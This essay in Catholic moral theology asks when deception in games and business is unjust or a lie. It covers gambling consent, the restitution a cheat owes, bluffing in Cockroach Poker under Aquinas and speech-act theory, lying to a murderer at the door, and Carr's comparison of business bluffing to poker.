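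The maxim has limits. A son cannot consent to lose money that belongs to his father. Consent also removes only the injustice to the person who consents, not other wrongs. Francis de Sales, the seventeenth-century bishop of Geneva, used this second limit to object to all gambling. He granted that the players' agreement might show that nobody had been cheated, but he still thought it unreasonable for money to go to someone who had not earned it by skill and work.

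This limit makes Rebello's verdict on feigned fear harder to justify than it looks. Consent explains why the player owes no restitution, but it does not by itself explain why he has committed no sin, because Aquinas thought a lie wrong even when it injures nobody. To clear the player completely, one must also argue that a worried look at the card table is not a lie. Cajetan's defense of the feigned flight at Ai is stronger when applied to the card player, because his opponents know that the look may be false, whereas the men of Ai did not know that the flight might be. The defense is less helpful to a player who says aloud that he has a bad hand.

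### The expert who plays the beginner

Some deceptions take place before the game begins. Bonacina asked whether a man sins if he pretends to know less about a game than he does in order to draw others into playing, as a hustler does. The hustler may play honestly once the bets are placed, and the rules may allow him to feign weakness during a hand. But the rules bind and protect the players only because they have agreed to play, and the hustler uses deception to get that agreement.

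Birr reports that in a closely related case, Soto and Salas required anyone who lured an inexperienced player into a game to return the winnings, because a contract without free consent is void. Masterson was much more lenient. He took his example from a comic poem by Bret Harte, in which a Chinese card player smiles innocently and claims not to understand euchre. Masterson would have hesitated to make him repay anything. He wrote that conscientious Christians do the same every day to attract heavier stakes, and that it "does not, and ought not to deceive anyone".

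This is too easy on the hustler. If his act deceived nobody, it would not attract higher stakes, and he would have no reason to put it on. Masterson may be right about friends who all know that the man complaining about his game will probably win, but a stranger does not know this.

Harte's player turns out to have twenty-four jacks up his sleeves and wax on his fingernails, and for this Masterson does demand restitution. He leaves out the poem's joke, that the opponent, Nye, has also stuffed his sleeve with cards. Aquinas had considered a similar case. Where civil law forbade gambling profits, a man who won from the person who had enticed him to play had to give the money to the poor rather than return it, since the loser did not deserve to get it back.

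### How equal must the players be?

Even an expert who hides nothing may have an unfair advantage. Slater thought it unfair for two expert whist players to team up and take the money of two novices. In 1583 the Dominican Francisco García wrote that equality required the chances of gain and loss to be fairly divided between the players, and anyone with a large advantage to disclose it. The advantage might be physical strength in a contest or better information about the subject of a bet. A player who kept quiet about it had to return his winnings. If the other player knew and accepted the odds, the consent maxim applied and neither player could complain.

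A player could also make a game unequal by avoiding the risk of having to pay. Castile passed a law in 1553 that voided debts from gambling on credit, so a man who played on credit there could collect if he won and refuse to pay if he lost. Where that law did not apply, some theologians argued that the loser must pay, partly because a game in which only one side can lose is unequal. The Franciscan Enrique de Villalobos said the same of someone who secretly does not intend to pay, or who plans to sue to recover his losses.

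Skill is harder to judge, because most people think a good player deserves to win. Suppose an expert wins seven games in ten against an opponent, and each stakes 100 a game. On average the expert gains 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 per game. The players could restore the balance by having the expert stake 70 and the opponent 30, which makes the expert's average gain 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 70 = 0. Few card players do this calculation or would enjoy a game in which practice brought no reward.

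According to Masterson, De Lugo held that a player who knows he is notably superior, and wins from someone notably weaker, must give the money back. The nineteenth-century Italian Jesuit Antonio Ballerini disagreed. He argued that if the loser knew his opponent was superior, we may presume he accepted the risk, and if he played without knowing, he should blame his own rashness.

The first half of Ballerini's argument is sound, and de Lugo's rule seems too severe for a keen amateur who pays to test himself against a champion. The second half works for a man who plays strangers without asking questions. It works badly when the expert has deliberately lost several small games first, because an opponent who then concludes that they are evenly matched is not being rash. García's rule of disclosure handles both cases better, because the amateur can still play the champion, and the other man learns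 the one fact he needed. It also covers an opponent whose advantage nobody could guess by looking, such as a machine.

A duty to disclose leaves open how large an advantage must be before a player has to mention it. Nobody expected exact equality. Slater thought a bookmaker could do honest business while arranging his bets to come out ahead overall, which would be impossible if every bet had to be perfectly even. Masterson spoke of a "more or less equal" hope and risk, and admitted that moralists disagreed about what destroyed that equality.

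Such disagreements could themselves affect what a winner had to do. In 1577 the Dominican Bartolomé de Medina proposed that a person in moral doubt may follow an opinion supported by good reasons, even if the opposite opinion has better ones, a position theologians called probabilism. In the late seventeenth century the Capuchin Martín de Torrecilla applied it to money won from someone playing on credit. He reasoned that because serious authors disagreed about whether the winner had to return the money, the winner could return it or keep it with an equally good conscience. A winner with superior skill could make the same argument by citing Ballerini against de Lugo. Probabilism had powerful critics, and popes condemned many of its defenders' conclusions in the 1660s and 1670s.

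### What a cheat owes

Suppose Carla and David each put 100 into a pot. In a fair game each would win half the time, but David has marked the cards, and he takes all 200. What must he give back?

David owes Carla at least the 100 that she staked. Aquinas explains in *Restitution* that restitution puts a person back in possession of what is hers, and that the wrongdoer must restore as much as he took. The Law of Moses made a thief repay four sheep for each one he stole, but Aquinas regarded the extra three as a penalty, which only a judge can impose, so David owes Carla only her loss until a court convicts him.

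Masterson thought that Carla lost more than her stake. He wrote that a cheat must also compensate the loser for "the hope of winning" that she would have had in a fair game, because that hope "had a money value" and the cheat stole it. Carla had an even chance of gaining 100, so her hope was worth 50. On this reckoning, David owes her 150.

Aquinas gives this claim some support. He distinguishes taking what someone has from preventing her from getting what she was on the way to having. A man who digs up a farmer's seeds owes something for the lost harvest, but not its full price, since frost or birds might have spoiled it anyway. A sensible person must estimate the amount from the circumstances. Carla was on the way to winning in much the same sense. She could not demand the full 100 she might have won, but a discount to 50 looks reasonable.

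The trouble is that this counts her hope and leaves out her risk. In a fair game she had an even chance of gaining 100 and an even chance of losing 100:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0

In a fair game, she would on average have gone home with the 100 she brought. If David returns it, she is in that same position, and if he pays 150, she is 50 better off. Her even chance of winning 200 was also worth 100, but adding that to her stake would count the same 100 twice, because the stake was the price of the chance. Similarly, when organizers cancel a raffle, a ticket holder may ask for her money back, but not for the value of the ticket as well.

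Masterson's account of gambling supports the same conclusion. He justified a winner's profit by saying that the winner's risk was equivalent to the money he won. If risk and hope balance for an honest winner, they balance for Carla as well. Even if she wanted a real chance at 200 rather than an average, she can have that chance again by staking her 100 in an honest game once David has returned it. The hope of winning therefore adds nothing to what he owes in this example.

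It can add something in other games. If Carla is the better player and would win six times in ten, a fair game is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 to her beyond her stake. Suppose instead that the deal was fair, but David swapped a card halfway through the hand, when Carla had an 80 percent chance of winning. Her share of the pot was then worth 160, so he took 60 more than her stake. In these cases Masterson is right, and returning the 100 is not enough.

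The correction cannot reduce what David owes. If Carla is the weaker player and would win only four times in ten, a fair game would have cost her 20 on average, but David may not return 80 and keep the rest. She agreed to risk her money in a fair game and he did not give her one, so none of it became his. If he marks the cards and loses anyway, he owes her only the stake she has won. He has still sinned, as Aquinas says of a man who attempts violence and fails.

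The Catechism also requires anyone who knowingly assists in a theft or benefits from it to make restitution in proportion to their responsibility and their share of the goods. It requires the thief to return any profit that the owner "would have legitimately obtained" from the goods. If David kept Carla's money for a year, she could claim the interest she would have earned on it. She could not claim the pot, because nobody knows whether she would have won it.

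### Cheating in the Catechism

The Catechism discusses gambling in paragraph 2413, under the commandment against stealing and directly after contracts and restitution. It says that games of chance and wagers "are not in themselves contrary to justice" but become unacceptable when they deprive someone of what he needs to provide for himself or others, and that the passion for gambling can enslave a person. It classes cheating and unfair wagers as grave matter, serious enough for mortal sin, unless the damage is so slight that the victim "cannot reasonably consider it significant".

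The Catechism's paragraph does not define cheating, so a confessor still has to ask what the players had agreed to, much as Bonacina would have done. He also has to know something about the loser's finances, because, as the sixteenth-century Dominican Juan de Pedraza observed, what is little for one player may be a lot for another. The Catechism likewise measures the damage from the victim's side, though the word "reasonably" limits what a loser can call significant. America, a Jesuit magazine, quoted the paragraph in connection with a disputed poker hand that cost one player more than a quarter of a million dollars.

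## False statements made in play: are they lies?

The players' agreement explains why a bluffer may keep the pot, but it does not settle whether a bluffer who says something false has lied. The question is easier to isolate in a game without money, such as Cockroach Poker, which a reader asked Ferguson about. Each card shows an animal. A player lays a card face down in front of an opponent and says which animal it is, truthfully or not, and the opponent must say whether the claim is right. The opponent takes a penalty if he guesses wrong; otherwise, the player who passed the card takes it.

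Suppose Anna passes Ben a cockroach card and says, "This is a frog." Ferguson excused such moves partly because he doubted whether the player intends to deceive anyone. His conclusion may be right, but this reason is weak. Anna wants Ben to believe that the card is a frog. He knows that she will probably deceive him at some point in the evening, but not whether she is doing it now. The Catechism's definition of a lie, which Ferguson quotes, seems to fit her statement exactly. If she has not lied, it must be because of the kind of statement she made.

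### The case that Anna lied

Anna's sentence has all three features that Aquinas separated in *Lying*. It is false, she means to say something false, and she wants to deceive Ben. For Aquinas, saying it in a game does not excuse it.

Her statement may be a lie even if nobody at the table had any reason to believe it, as Brower (2024) shows in *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying*. On his reading of Aquinas, a person asserts something when he does anything observable, such as speaking or nodding, in order to express it. He lies when he asserts what he believes is false, whether or not anyone trusts him. Brower imagines a guilty defendant who knows that the judge and jury are certain of his guilt, but who will go free as long as he does not confess. If he says "I am innocent", he has surely lied, though he had no hope of deceiving anyone. So has a child who denies stealing gum to parents who know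 that she took it.

John Skalko, a Thomist whose book *Disordered Actions* (2019) Austriaco quotes, bases the strict view on the purpose of speech. He grants that people also use speech to encourage or correct one another, but thinks these uses must stay subordinate to its primary purpose of conveying what is on the speaker's mind. A coach may encourage a nervous player by telling her that she has trained well, provided he thinks she has. Likewise, Anna may use her words to win the game, provided they are true. In *'I Cannot Tell a Lie'*, a lecture for the Thomistic Institute, Tomaszewski (2026) also argues from the natural purpose of speech and makes no exception for hard cases.

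If Anna lied, her lie was presumably jocose, but it is an odd example, because Aquinas's humorous liar does not mean to deceive anybody and Anna does. In *Lying*, Aquinas also fitted his three kinds of lie to Augustine's older list of eight. One of the eight, told out of too great a desire to please, is Aquinas's jocose lie. Another benefits one person by harming someone else, and Aquinas counted it as mischievous. A spoken bluff for money looks more like the mischievous lie, because the bluffer gains what her opponent loses. A strict reader can avoid this harsh verdict by borrowing from the moralists who treated games as contracts and saying that a willing player who loses his stake has not been wronged. Anna and Ben are not playing for money, so her lie would be venial at worst.

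The best evidence for the strict reading is that Aquinas refused to excuse humorous lies. If a falsehood that nobody believes is still a lie, then presumably one that deceives somebody is too. But his definition of lying covers only statements, by which he meant speech that reveals what a person thinks. Janet Smith (2011) points out in *Lying: a Metaphysical Issue before a Moral Issue* that Aquinas, in his commentary on Aristotle, reports that poetry and rhetoric are not speech of this kind. He therefore knew that people can say a sentence without stating it as true, and perhaps Anna has done that.

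### Deceiving Ben with the truth

Tollefsen, in *Lying and Christian Ethics* (2014), also holds that every lie is wrong, but for different reasons. He thinks a lie damages the liar's integrity, because what he shows no longer matches what he thinks, and his community with other people. In his view, readers misunderstand Aquinas when they take him to be arguing from the natural function of speech. He also insists that only an assertion can be a lie, since otherwise actors would be lying on stage.

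In a passage that Austriaco quotes, Tollefsen allows players to intend to deceive one another. Everyone at the table anticipates and accepts bluffing, so a player who falls for a bluff is not a dupe the way the victim of a lie is. But Tollefsen requires the player to lead her opponent from something true to a false conclusion, without asserting anything false. A poker player with a bad hand could remark that she has had wonderful cards all evening, if that is true, and let the others infer that her current hand is good too.

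In Cockroach Poker, this rule would apparently let Anna say "This is a frog" only when it is one. She could still try to sound nervous so that Ben would not believe her. But Ferguson's correspondent observed that a player who only told the truth would lose and the game would be broken. Tollefsen could avoid this result by treating a player's announcement as he treats an actor's lines, since his ban covers only assertions. The passage does not say whether he would.

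Brower's reading of Aquinas may make even the remark about wonderful cards a lie. If you invite a friend to the movies and he replies, "I've got to work", he has also told you that he can't come. Brower calls this an indirect assertion. The poker player may likewise have indirectly asserted that her present hand is good, and if so, she has lied. Brower concludes that all deceptive assertions are lies, because nobody can deceive with an assertion without somehow expressing the falsehood he wants the other person to believe.

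Cockroach Poker provides a counterexample. Anna passes Ben a frog card, says "This is a frog", and hopes that he will call her a liar. She wants him to believe that the card is not a frog, but she has said that it is, and she has not expressed the opposite even indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a move a double bluff. By the traditional definition it is not a lie, because the speaker believes what she says.

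In the Latin that Smith gives, Aquinas says that a person who speaks the truth still lies if he has the will to say something false (*voluntatem falsum dicendi*). First Things' *Why Tollefsen and Pruss are Wrong about Lying* takes a stricter view of true statements, quoting an English version that has "the will to deceive" instead. Anna has no will to say something false when she passes a real frog and calls it a frog, so her truthful bluff is innocent even on a strict reading of Aquinas, and only her false bluff needs a defense.

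### Jokes, plays and polite phrases

The most promising defense is that Anna asserted nothing. Stewart Clem, another Thomist whom Austriaco quotes, says this of jokes, acting and imaginative play. In his view, the speaker's words do not match what he thinks, but he is not presenting them as what he thinks, so they do not go against his mind in the way a lie does. Medieval teachers relied on a similar idea. A text on lying in Dallas Medieval Texts' *Lie (Mendacium)* mentions fictions used for teaching in the schools, such as supposing that the Incarnation has not yet happened. It concludes that false words are not always a sign of sin.

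None of these cases quite matches Anna's. A theater audience knows that every line is part of the performance, and students know which supposition their teacher has asked them to make. Augustine excused jokes because the joker's tone shows that he is joking, whereas Anna is trying to sound sincere. Ben knows that players may make false announcements, but he doesn't know whether this is one of them. A defender of Anna has to show that this general understanding is enough to keep her announcement from being a lie, without a signal each time.

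Polite phrases are a closer parallel, because they sometimes do mislead people. In *Living a Christian Life*, the American moral theologian Germain Grisez (1993), though strict about lying, allows a dinner guest to thank the host for a "fine meal and enjoyable evening" after bad food and dull conversation. By convention, such phrases express the respect due to a host, not the guest's opinion of the cooking. The guest may use them even if he foresees that someone unfamiliar with the custom will take them literally. On this view, a convention can change what words mean even when the speaker gives no sign that he isn't speaking literally.

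But the guest's phrase has a second meaning, and that meaning is true. If "This is a frog" does not mean that the card is a frog, the best candidate for its meaning is roughly "I am calling this a frog. Do you accept?" Slater's encyclopedia article *Lying* discusses a comparable case, a prisoner who pleads "not guilty". Everyone in court understands him, and Slater thought that the plea is true in the sense it has there, whether or not he committed the crime. He explained that the place, the time, the person and the manner of speaking all form part of a statement. A plea requires the prosecution to prove its case, much as Anna's announcement requires Ben to make a guess.

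Grisez also mentions games directly, and finds no untruthfulness when players bluff or armies feint, because everyone involved understands that deception may occur and the deceptive acts are "neither intended nor understood as self-expressive". He is discussing actions and does not expressly say that players may speak falsely, but his reason applies equally to words, since nobody at the table thinks that Anna is confiding in Ben.

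Grisez has a low opinion of humorous lies, but he objects to teasing, in which someone tells a credulous person something frightening, enjoys the reaction and then reveals the truth. Grisez thinks that this manipulates the victim, who is typically a child or a subordinate. Anna also deceives Ben and then reveals the truth, but Ben sat down expecting to be deceived and will have a chance to fool her on a later turn.

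### Austriaco's account of speech in games

Austriaco develops this defense with the help of speech-act theory, which studies what people do by speaking. The British philosopher J. L. Austin introduced it in lectures at Harvard in 1955. Suppose a librarian announces, "The library is closing in fifteen minutes." Austin distinguished three acts here:

- The *locutionary* act is uttering words with that literal meaning.
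- The *illocutionary* act is what she does in uttering them, such as informing the readers or asking them to pack up.
- The *perlocutionary* act is the effect on her listeners, who gather their things and leave.

Austin's student John Searle sorted illocutionary acts into five kinds. Assertives state what the speaker believes, directives try to get the listener to do something, and commissives commit the speaker to doing something. Expressives, such as greetings and apologies, convey feelings and attitudes. Declaratives make something so, as when a couple exchange marriage vows.

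Austriaco fits this into Aquinas's analysis of acts by matter and form. The words are the matter, and the illocutionary act is the form that determines what kind of speech they are. A patient who is ill lies if he tells his doctor that he is well, but a colleague who is ill does not lie if he says the same when the doctor greets him in the corridor. Austriaco defines a lie as an assertive act that fails to show what the speaker thinks. Other kinds of speech can also go wrong, as in a botched greeting or an invalid vow, but these failures are not lies.

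Austriaco applies this to Balderdash, a game in which players invent definitions for obscure English words and try to pass them off as real. He thinks Aquinas would call these definitions venial lies. Austriaco disagrees, arguing that the players' words do not signify what is in their minds and are not meant to. They are moves aimed at winning, and he concludes that they can be successful or unsuccessful but not true or false. By this account, Anna did not lie when she called the cockroach a frog, and she would not have been telling the truth if it had been a frog.

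Part of his evidence comes from other primates. Female baboons, for example, grunt quietly to make peace with opponents after a fight. This supports his claim that vocal sounds serve several purposes, but it does little to support the further step he needs, because a grunt doesn't describe anything, as Anna's sentence about a card does.

Anna's sentence also seems to be either true or false, because the players need to know which it is to score the turn. If Ben says that the card is not a frog, they turn it over and find that he is right. Austriaco does not need to claim that the sentence is neither. A teacher who sets a true-or-false test may write "Canberra is the largest city in Australia", knowing that careless students will accept it. The sentence has a meaning, and it is false, but the teacher has not asserted it and so has not lied. In much the same way, Anna has said something false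 without vouching for it.

Ben doesn't simply take Anna's word that the card is a frog. He watches her face, remembers her last few announcements and guesses. Her trick differs in this way from an example of Austriaco's that might seem to count against her, in which a librarian announces closing time only to clear the room and the readers take her word for it. Like Anna's trick, the announcement works only if people believe it, and for that reason Austriaco says that the librarian has lied, even though her aim was to make people leave.

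The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Charles Fried that explains the difference. Fried held that asserting something means assuring the listener, at least implicitly, that it is true. The librarian gives this assurance and Anna does not. Fried's theory does not excuse Brower's defendant either. The court does not believe him, but he still gives his word that he is innocent, and nobody has told him that his word does not count. In Cockroach Poker, the rules release players from standing behind what they say about the cards. This release is a much better defense for Anna than Ben's suspicion.

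A strict reader can still reply that she chose false words because they were false, and that this is all Aquinas meant by speaking against one's mind. But the teacher chose false words for the same reason, and few people would think the teacher had sinned.

### If Anna cannot lie, can she tell the truth?

Skalko objects to views of this kind in his reply to Kemp and Sullivan, two philosophers who had discussed a householder hiding Jews from the Nazis. They argued that she asserts nothing when she denies that the Jews are there, because nobody could reasonably expect the truth from her. Skalko found it strange that, on this account, she could not tell the Nazis the truth either.

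This is not much of a problem in a card game. If Anna passes a frog card and calls it a frog, she has said something true but has not vouched for it, just as a test can include true statements that nobody is vouching for. The players lose nothing, because they can easily speak outside the game when they need to. Austriaco makes the same reply. He thinks a coach who exaggerates his team's abilities before a championship game is encouraging the players, not informing them. But if a player interrupts to ask the score of their last win, the coach must give the real score, because the player is now asking for information.

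All the theologians agree that Anna must tell the truth if Ben asks how many penalty cards he has, or if a newcomer asks whether he may look at a card before answering. For Skalko, a false answer is a lie because every false assertion is. Austriaco and Clem would say that she is now telling people things rather than making moves in the game. If the game were played for money, a false answer about the score could also be cheating, and she would owe restitution.

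Remarks that only appear to leave the game are hard to judge. Suppose Anna says, "Seriously, it's a frog. Just take it, so we can all go home." Most players would treat this as part of the bluff, since a bluffer has every reason to say it. Suppose instead that she puts her cards down, says she has to catch a train and asks Ben to believe her this once. If she then lies to him about the card, she has used his trust in her word outside the game to win a turn, and she can no longer appeal to the rules.

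### Who decides that the words are only a move?

If a speaker could decide privately that her words were a move in a game, she could excuse any lie. Skalko therefore insists that a society's conventions, not the speaker, determine what counts as an assertion. Austriaco agrees. He says that guests in Asian societies always tell a hostess that her food is delicious, a custom he learned as a child by watching which answers people praised and which they criticized.

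Cockroach Poker is a clearer case than any custom about food, because its rules explicitly allow players to name the wrong animal. Ferguson was most confident that there is no sin when all the players have heard the instructions at the start. This condition matters if, for example, a small child joins the table and nobody explains the game to him. When Anna tells him that the card is a frog, he takes it like any other remark from an adult, and if she knows this, she is simply telling a child something false.

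Whether a spoken bluff in poker is a lie depends more on custom. The game does not require players to say anything about their cards, so "I have an ace" is not a move as "This is a frog" is. Among regulars who make such claims in every other hand, the custom of the table may release them from vouching for what they say. A player has a weaker defense if he sits down with quiet strangers and solemnly assures one of them that he has an ace. If the laws of the game include local custom, as Bonacina held, the same sentence could be a lie in one card room and a legitimate bluff in another. "Not at home" depends on custom in the same way, though this may look suspiciously convenient.

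### Spies and the murderer at the door

Austriaco extends his account beyond literal games. He argues that rival intelligence services in a war expect to deceive each other, so false statements between their agents cannot be lies while the agents are acting as spies. He says the same of undercover police in a drug gang, and of a Dutch citizen who tells a Gestapo agent there are no Jews in her basement. He thinks both sides in each case know they are in a bluffing game.

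The extension fits some of these cases badly, even on his own terms. He says that both sides must be aware of the context in which they are speaking, but an undercover agent succeeds only as long as the other side does not know that it is playing against him. Garbo's German handlers knew that the British would try to deceive them, but they thought his letters came from their own agent. Similarly, a drug dealer knows that the police are after him, but not that the man buying him a drink is a policeman.

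The householder is in a better position, because the Gestapo agent knows that she may be hiding someone. But he only expects that she might deceive him, whereas Ben has agreed to let Anna deceive him. If expecting deceit were enough to keep a false statement from being a lie, a smuggler could not lie to a customs officer, and Brower's defendant could not lie to the court.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute about a similar case, in which a robber seizes a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that the victim asserts nothing when he says he has none, because he does not think the robber is justified in believing him. Alan Strudler replied that a robber may find his victim credible without thinking him trustworthy, since a frightened man has a strong motive to tell the truth. The Gestapo agent can reason the same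 way, which is presumably why he asks.

Skalko's puzzle about truth-telling is also much harder to answer here than at the card table. Suppose the family in the basement escaped last night, and the householder truthfully tells the agent that nobody is there. She wants him to believe her and go away. It seems obvious that she has told him the truth, but if the two of them are in a bluffing game, she has only made another move. Austriaco allows them to step outside the game when the agent asks whether it is lunchtime, because the answer makes no difference to the search. That exception does not cover her statement, because the search is about whether anyone is in the basement.

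Austriaco's strongest argument is that even virtuous people approve of deceiving the agent. He takes this as a sign that society already has a convention about such conversations, much as it has one about a hostess's cooking. But people might approve because they think it is right to lie to a murderer. Most people who admire the householder would say that she lied and was right to. In a separate exchange about Grotius's definition, Skalko complained that writers confuse the question of whether lying is ever permissible with the question of what a lie is. Public approval is relevant mainly to the first question.

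Smith reaches a conclusion like Austriaco's without pretending that the agent is playing. She distinguishes falsehoods that a reasonable listener would not object to, such as compliments and jokes, from those told to an evildoer who very much wants the truth. She defends the second kind because it protects innocent people, and because wrongdoers forfeit many rights and may also forfeit a claim to the truth. Her account is open to Slater's objection to redefining lies, but it describes what happens at the door more accurately than Austriaco's.

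Stakes may matter too. Pruss (2016) imagines playing cards with a tyrant who will free innocent people if you win and kill them if you lose. He thinks you should cheat, because this is no longer a game and its rules no longer bind you. He suggests that a game has to be roughly "a bit of fun". If he is right, the threat to innocent lives makes the conversation at the door less like a game. Austriaco could answer that he needs only an analogy and that what matters is how the two people understand each other's words, but that understanding is what is in doubt.

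Theologians who think a bluff in a game is innocent can therefore still disagree about the murderer. Tollefsen would let the householder mislead him, but only with true statements. Clem thinks that whatever she does will involve some sin, and that lying may be the least sinful choice, a venial fault that is regrettable but forgivable. Grisez, the strictest of the three, would have her refuse to answer and urge the murderer to repent, because a murderer is still a neighbor. He applies this even when a totalitarian state sends officials to collect children for a death camp, and says that those in charge of the children should be prepared to die rather than lie. He does not think this makes the children's lives less valuable, since he would allow even deadly force to defend them. His reason is that a defender can use deadly force without choosing the attacker's death, but anyone who lies chooses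 to contradict what he believes.

The argument continues in the Catholic press. The Catholic Herald (2026) answered a priest, Fr Pine, partly by citing Jesuits in England during the persecution of Catholics. They taught that a servant could use a strict mental reservation to tell the sheriff that his master was hiding no priests. This is weak support for the householder, because Innocent XI later condemned such reservations.

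Austriaco's account also has the awkward consequence that if the householder cannot lie because she and the Gestapo agent are both in a bluffing game, the agent cannot lie either. If he promises her that the family will come to no harm, knowing that a train is waiting to deport them, Austriaco can call this a grave injustice but not a lie.

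## Bluffing in business: how far the comparison with games holds

A bluffer at cards can say that the other players agreed to let him deceive them. In January 1968 Albert Carr, an economist and business consultant, made a similar excuse for executives. In an essay for the *Harvard Business Review*, he compared business to poker, which "calls for distrust of the other fellow" and rewards cunning and concealment. Carr argued that since nobody thinks the worse of poker for this, nobody should think the worse of business because its standards differ from those of ordinary life. His definition of bluffing included "conscious misstatements, concealment of pertinent facts, or exaggeration", a list that the business-ethics teacher John Paul Rollert quotes in Chicago Booth's *Is Lying Part of Business?* Carr thought that an executive who never did any of these things worked at a heavy disadvantage.

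Philosophers usually read Carr's comparison as an argument from consent. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, sets out a version of it. In smaller steps, it runs:

1. Bluffing is a known practice in business.
2. Everyone who does business therefore expects it.
3. By doing business anyway, everyone agrees to it.
4. So a business bluff is no more a lie, and no more wrong, than a bluff in poker.

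The conclusion goes too far even if its premises are true. As with the moralists' consent maxim, a person's agreement to be deceived shows only that the deception does him no injustice. It may still be a lie. The comparison with poker also makes the conclusion seem better supported than it is. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, the philosopher Thomas Carson (1993) points out that poker players mostly bluff without words, by raising on a weak hand or looking pleased with a bad card. Business people usually bluff by making statements, which are often false.

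### Who has agreed to what

Bluffing in business is common. Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021) reviews several experiments on it. In one, 96 business students played a vehicle manufacturer buying aluminum hoods from a supplier. They knew the hood would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract worth much less to the supplier. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 2 percent told the truth, 43 percent concealed it and 55 percent lied.

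This doesn't show that the people on the other side expect to hear lies. The supplier presumably asked because an honest answer seemed possible. The Theology of Work Project replies to Carr that not everyone in business knows the rules of the game. Hagopian, in *My 'Final' Offer*, imagines a couple from Southern California who want a house overlooking Puget Sound. Similar houses sell for $200,000, but the owner sees that they don't know this and asks for $500,000. They offer $450,000, thinking it a bargain, and he pretends to hesitate before he accepts. A local buyer would recognize the act, but this couple doesn't know there is a game. Even experienced people may be unsure of the rules. A casino throws out a player with an ace up his sleeve, but business, as Rollert observes, has no line that clear.

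Whether people agree to business lies is harder to establish. Sherwood argues that they can't sensibly do so, because a conversation in which both sides openly allowed each other to lie would lose nearly all its meaning. Strudler's counterexample is Liar, Liar, a parlor game whose rules require players to tell falsehoods about their own lives. He adds that someone can agree to hear one lie in the next five minutes and still fall for it, since she doesn't know which statement it will be. So agreement is possible, but Strudler doubts that buyers and sellers have given it. He argues that accepting a ride from a friend who sometimes drives drunk doesn't mean you agree to the friend driving drunk.

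The ride also points to the biggest difference between a market and a card game. Anyone can easily stay away from a card table, but it is much harder to do without a home, and someone who needs a car to get to work will have to deal with someone who sells cars. Many employees have to negotiate as part of their jobs. Taking part in these circumstances is poor evidence that people accept the other side's habits.

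Strudler tries to save what is sound in Carr's argument by replacing consent with assumption of risk. He imagines Puritanical Paolo, who joins a poker game after announcing that he does not consent to any lies. The others laugh and play as usual. Strudler thinks Paolo can't complain, because he took the risk knowingly and voluntarily and it would be unfair to make the others change their game for him. On this view, a car buyer takes a similar risk that the dealer will lie about the lowest price she would accept, unless the buyer is too naive to know of the risk.

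The argument from assumption of risk is stronger when the buyer is freer. Someone with six dealers nearby takes the risk fairly freely, but a family facing eviction that has found only one affordable house does not. Like consent, assumption of risk can rebut the charge that a bluff is unjust, but not the charge that it is a lie.

### The $90,000 house

Carson developed his view using the case of a man who tells a prospective buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will accept for his house, although he would take $80,000.

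By the usual dictionary definition, the seller has lied, since he deliberately said something false in order to deceive. Carson accepted this in 1982, when he and two colleagues wrote that such bluffs are lies but usually permissible. By 1993 he had decided the definition was wrong, since a witness can lie under oath without expecting to deceive anyone, as Brower's guilty defendant does. Like Fried, Carson focused instead on the assurance a speaker gives, and he defined a lie as a deliberate false statement that the speaker *warrants*, or guarantees, to be true. We ordinarily give this guarantee whenever we state something, which is why "It's true that the sky is blue" means no more than "The sky is blue". But Carson thought that negotiators in his society don't guarantee what they say about their own limits. If so, the seller has not lied, for much the same reason that a player in Cockroach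 Poker has not.

There is some evidence for such a convention. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, cite a comment on the American Bar Association's rules of conduct for lawyers, which says that, by accepted convention, people do not ordinarily take a negotiator's estimates of value, or statements about what settlement would be acceptable, as statements of material fact. Popular judgments are similar. People call a woman shrewd if she must soon start a job a thousand miles away but says she is in no hurry to sell her house. They call it fraud if she says the house is in excellent condition when she knows of a serious hidden fault in the plumbing, though either statement might cost the buyer the same amount.

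Dees and Cramton attribute the difference to trust. Since I can't check your lowest price, I have little reason to believe what you say about it or to be candid about mine. In a later reply to Strudler, *Deception and Mutual Trust*, they still call deception in negotiation regrettable and make an exception only for "a few recreational contexts".

The lawyers' convention is good evidence about lawyers, but much weaker evidence about a couple buying their first house. The seller also says "absolutely" to give the guarantee that Carson thinks is missing. A card player who needs to be believed can stop playing for a moment, but the seller can't, because the whole conversation is about the price. If nothing he says about his limit carries a guarantee, then even when $90,000 really is his limit, he can't vouch for it and can only let the buyer walk away.

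Carson thought that a bluff, even if it is not a lie, is usually wrong unless the seller has good reason to believe that the buyer is also misstating her position. He based this on the work of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that we have several basic duties, any of which may give way to a weightier one. Carson added a principle of self-defense, under which the duty not to deceive someone weakens when that person is deceiving you. This principle does not excuse the seller if the buyer has said nothing about her limit or is unusually honest.

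This seems to create a dilemma. If the seller believes the buyer's claims, he can't think she is bluffing, and if he doesn't believe them, they can't hurt him. Carson replied that a bluff can do damage before anyone has time to doubt it. The seller may panic and make a rash offer, or show by his reaction how badly he needs to sell.

That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show that the seller needs to say anything false. He could usually protect himself by declining to discuss his limit, and Carson saw no serious objection to that. Strudler thinks that bluffs, unlike silence, let each side hint at its position without giving it away. His example is a Madrid taxi driver who declared that Strudler's ten boxes were far too many for his cab. The driver meant that the trip would be expensive and expected him to haggle. Strudler took him at his word and rented a car, so the driver lost the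 fare.

### Hidden flaws and unstated limits

Aquinas discusses commercial fraud in question 77 of the *Summa*'s treatment of the virtues. In the part translated in Liberty Fund's *Aquinas on fraudulent dealing*, he distinguishes hidden flaws from obvious ones. The seller must tell the buyer about a hidden flaw, because the buyer can't see it and so can't judge it. If the flaw is obvious, as when a horse has only one eye, the seller may keep quiet as long as he has lowered the price fairly, because a buyer who was told might demand too large a reduction. Cicero had joked about an auctioneer announcing that a house for sale was unhealthy. Aquinas replied that the owner need not announce the flaw publicly, which would frighten everyone off, but must tell the person who comes to buy.

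Aquinas was more lenient about market news. A merchant who brings grain to a town where it is scarce might know that other merchants are following with more. Aquinas thought that justice does not oblige him to tell the buyers, though telling them would be more virtuous.

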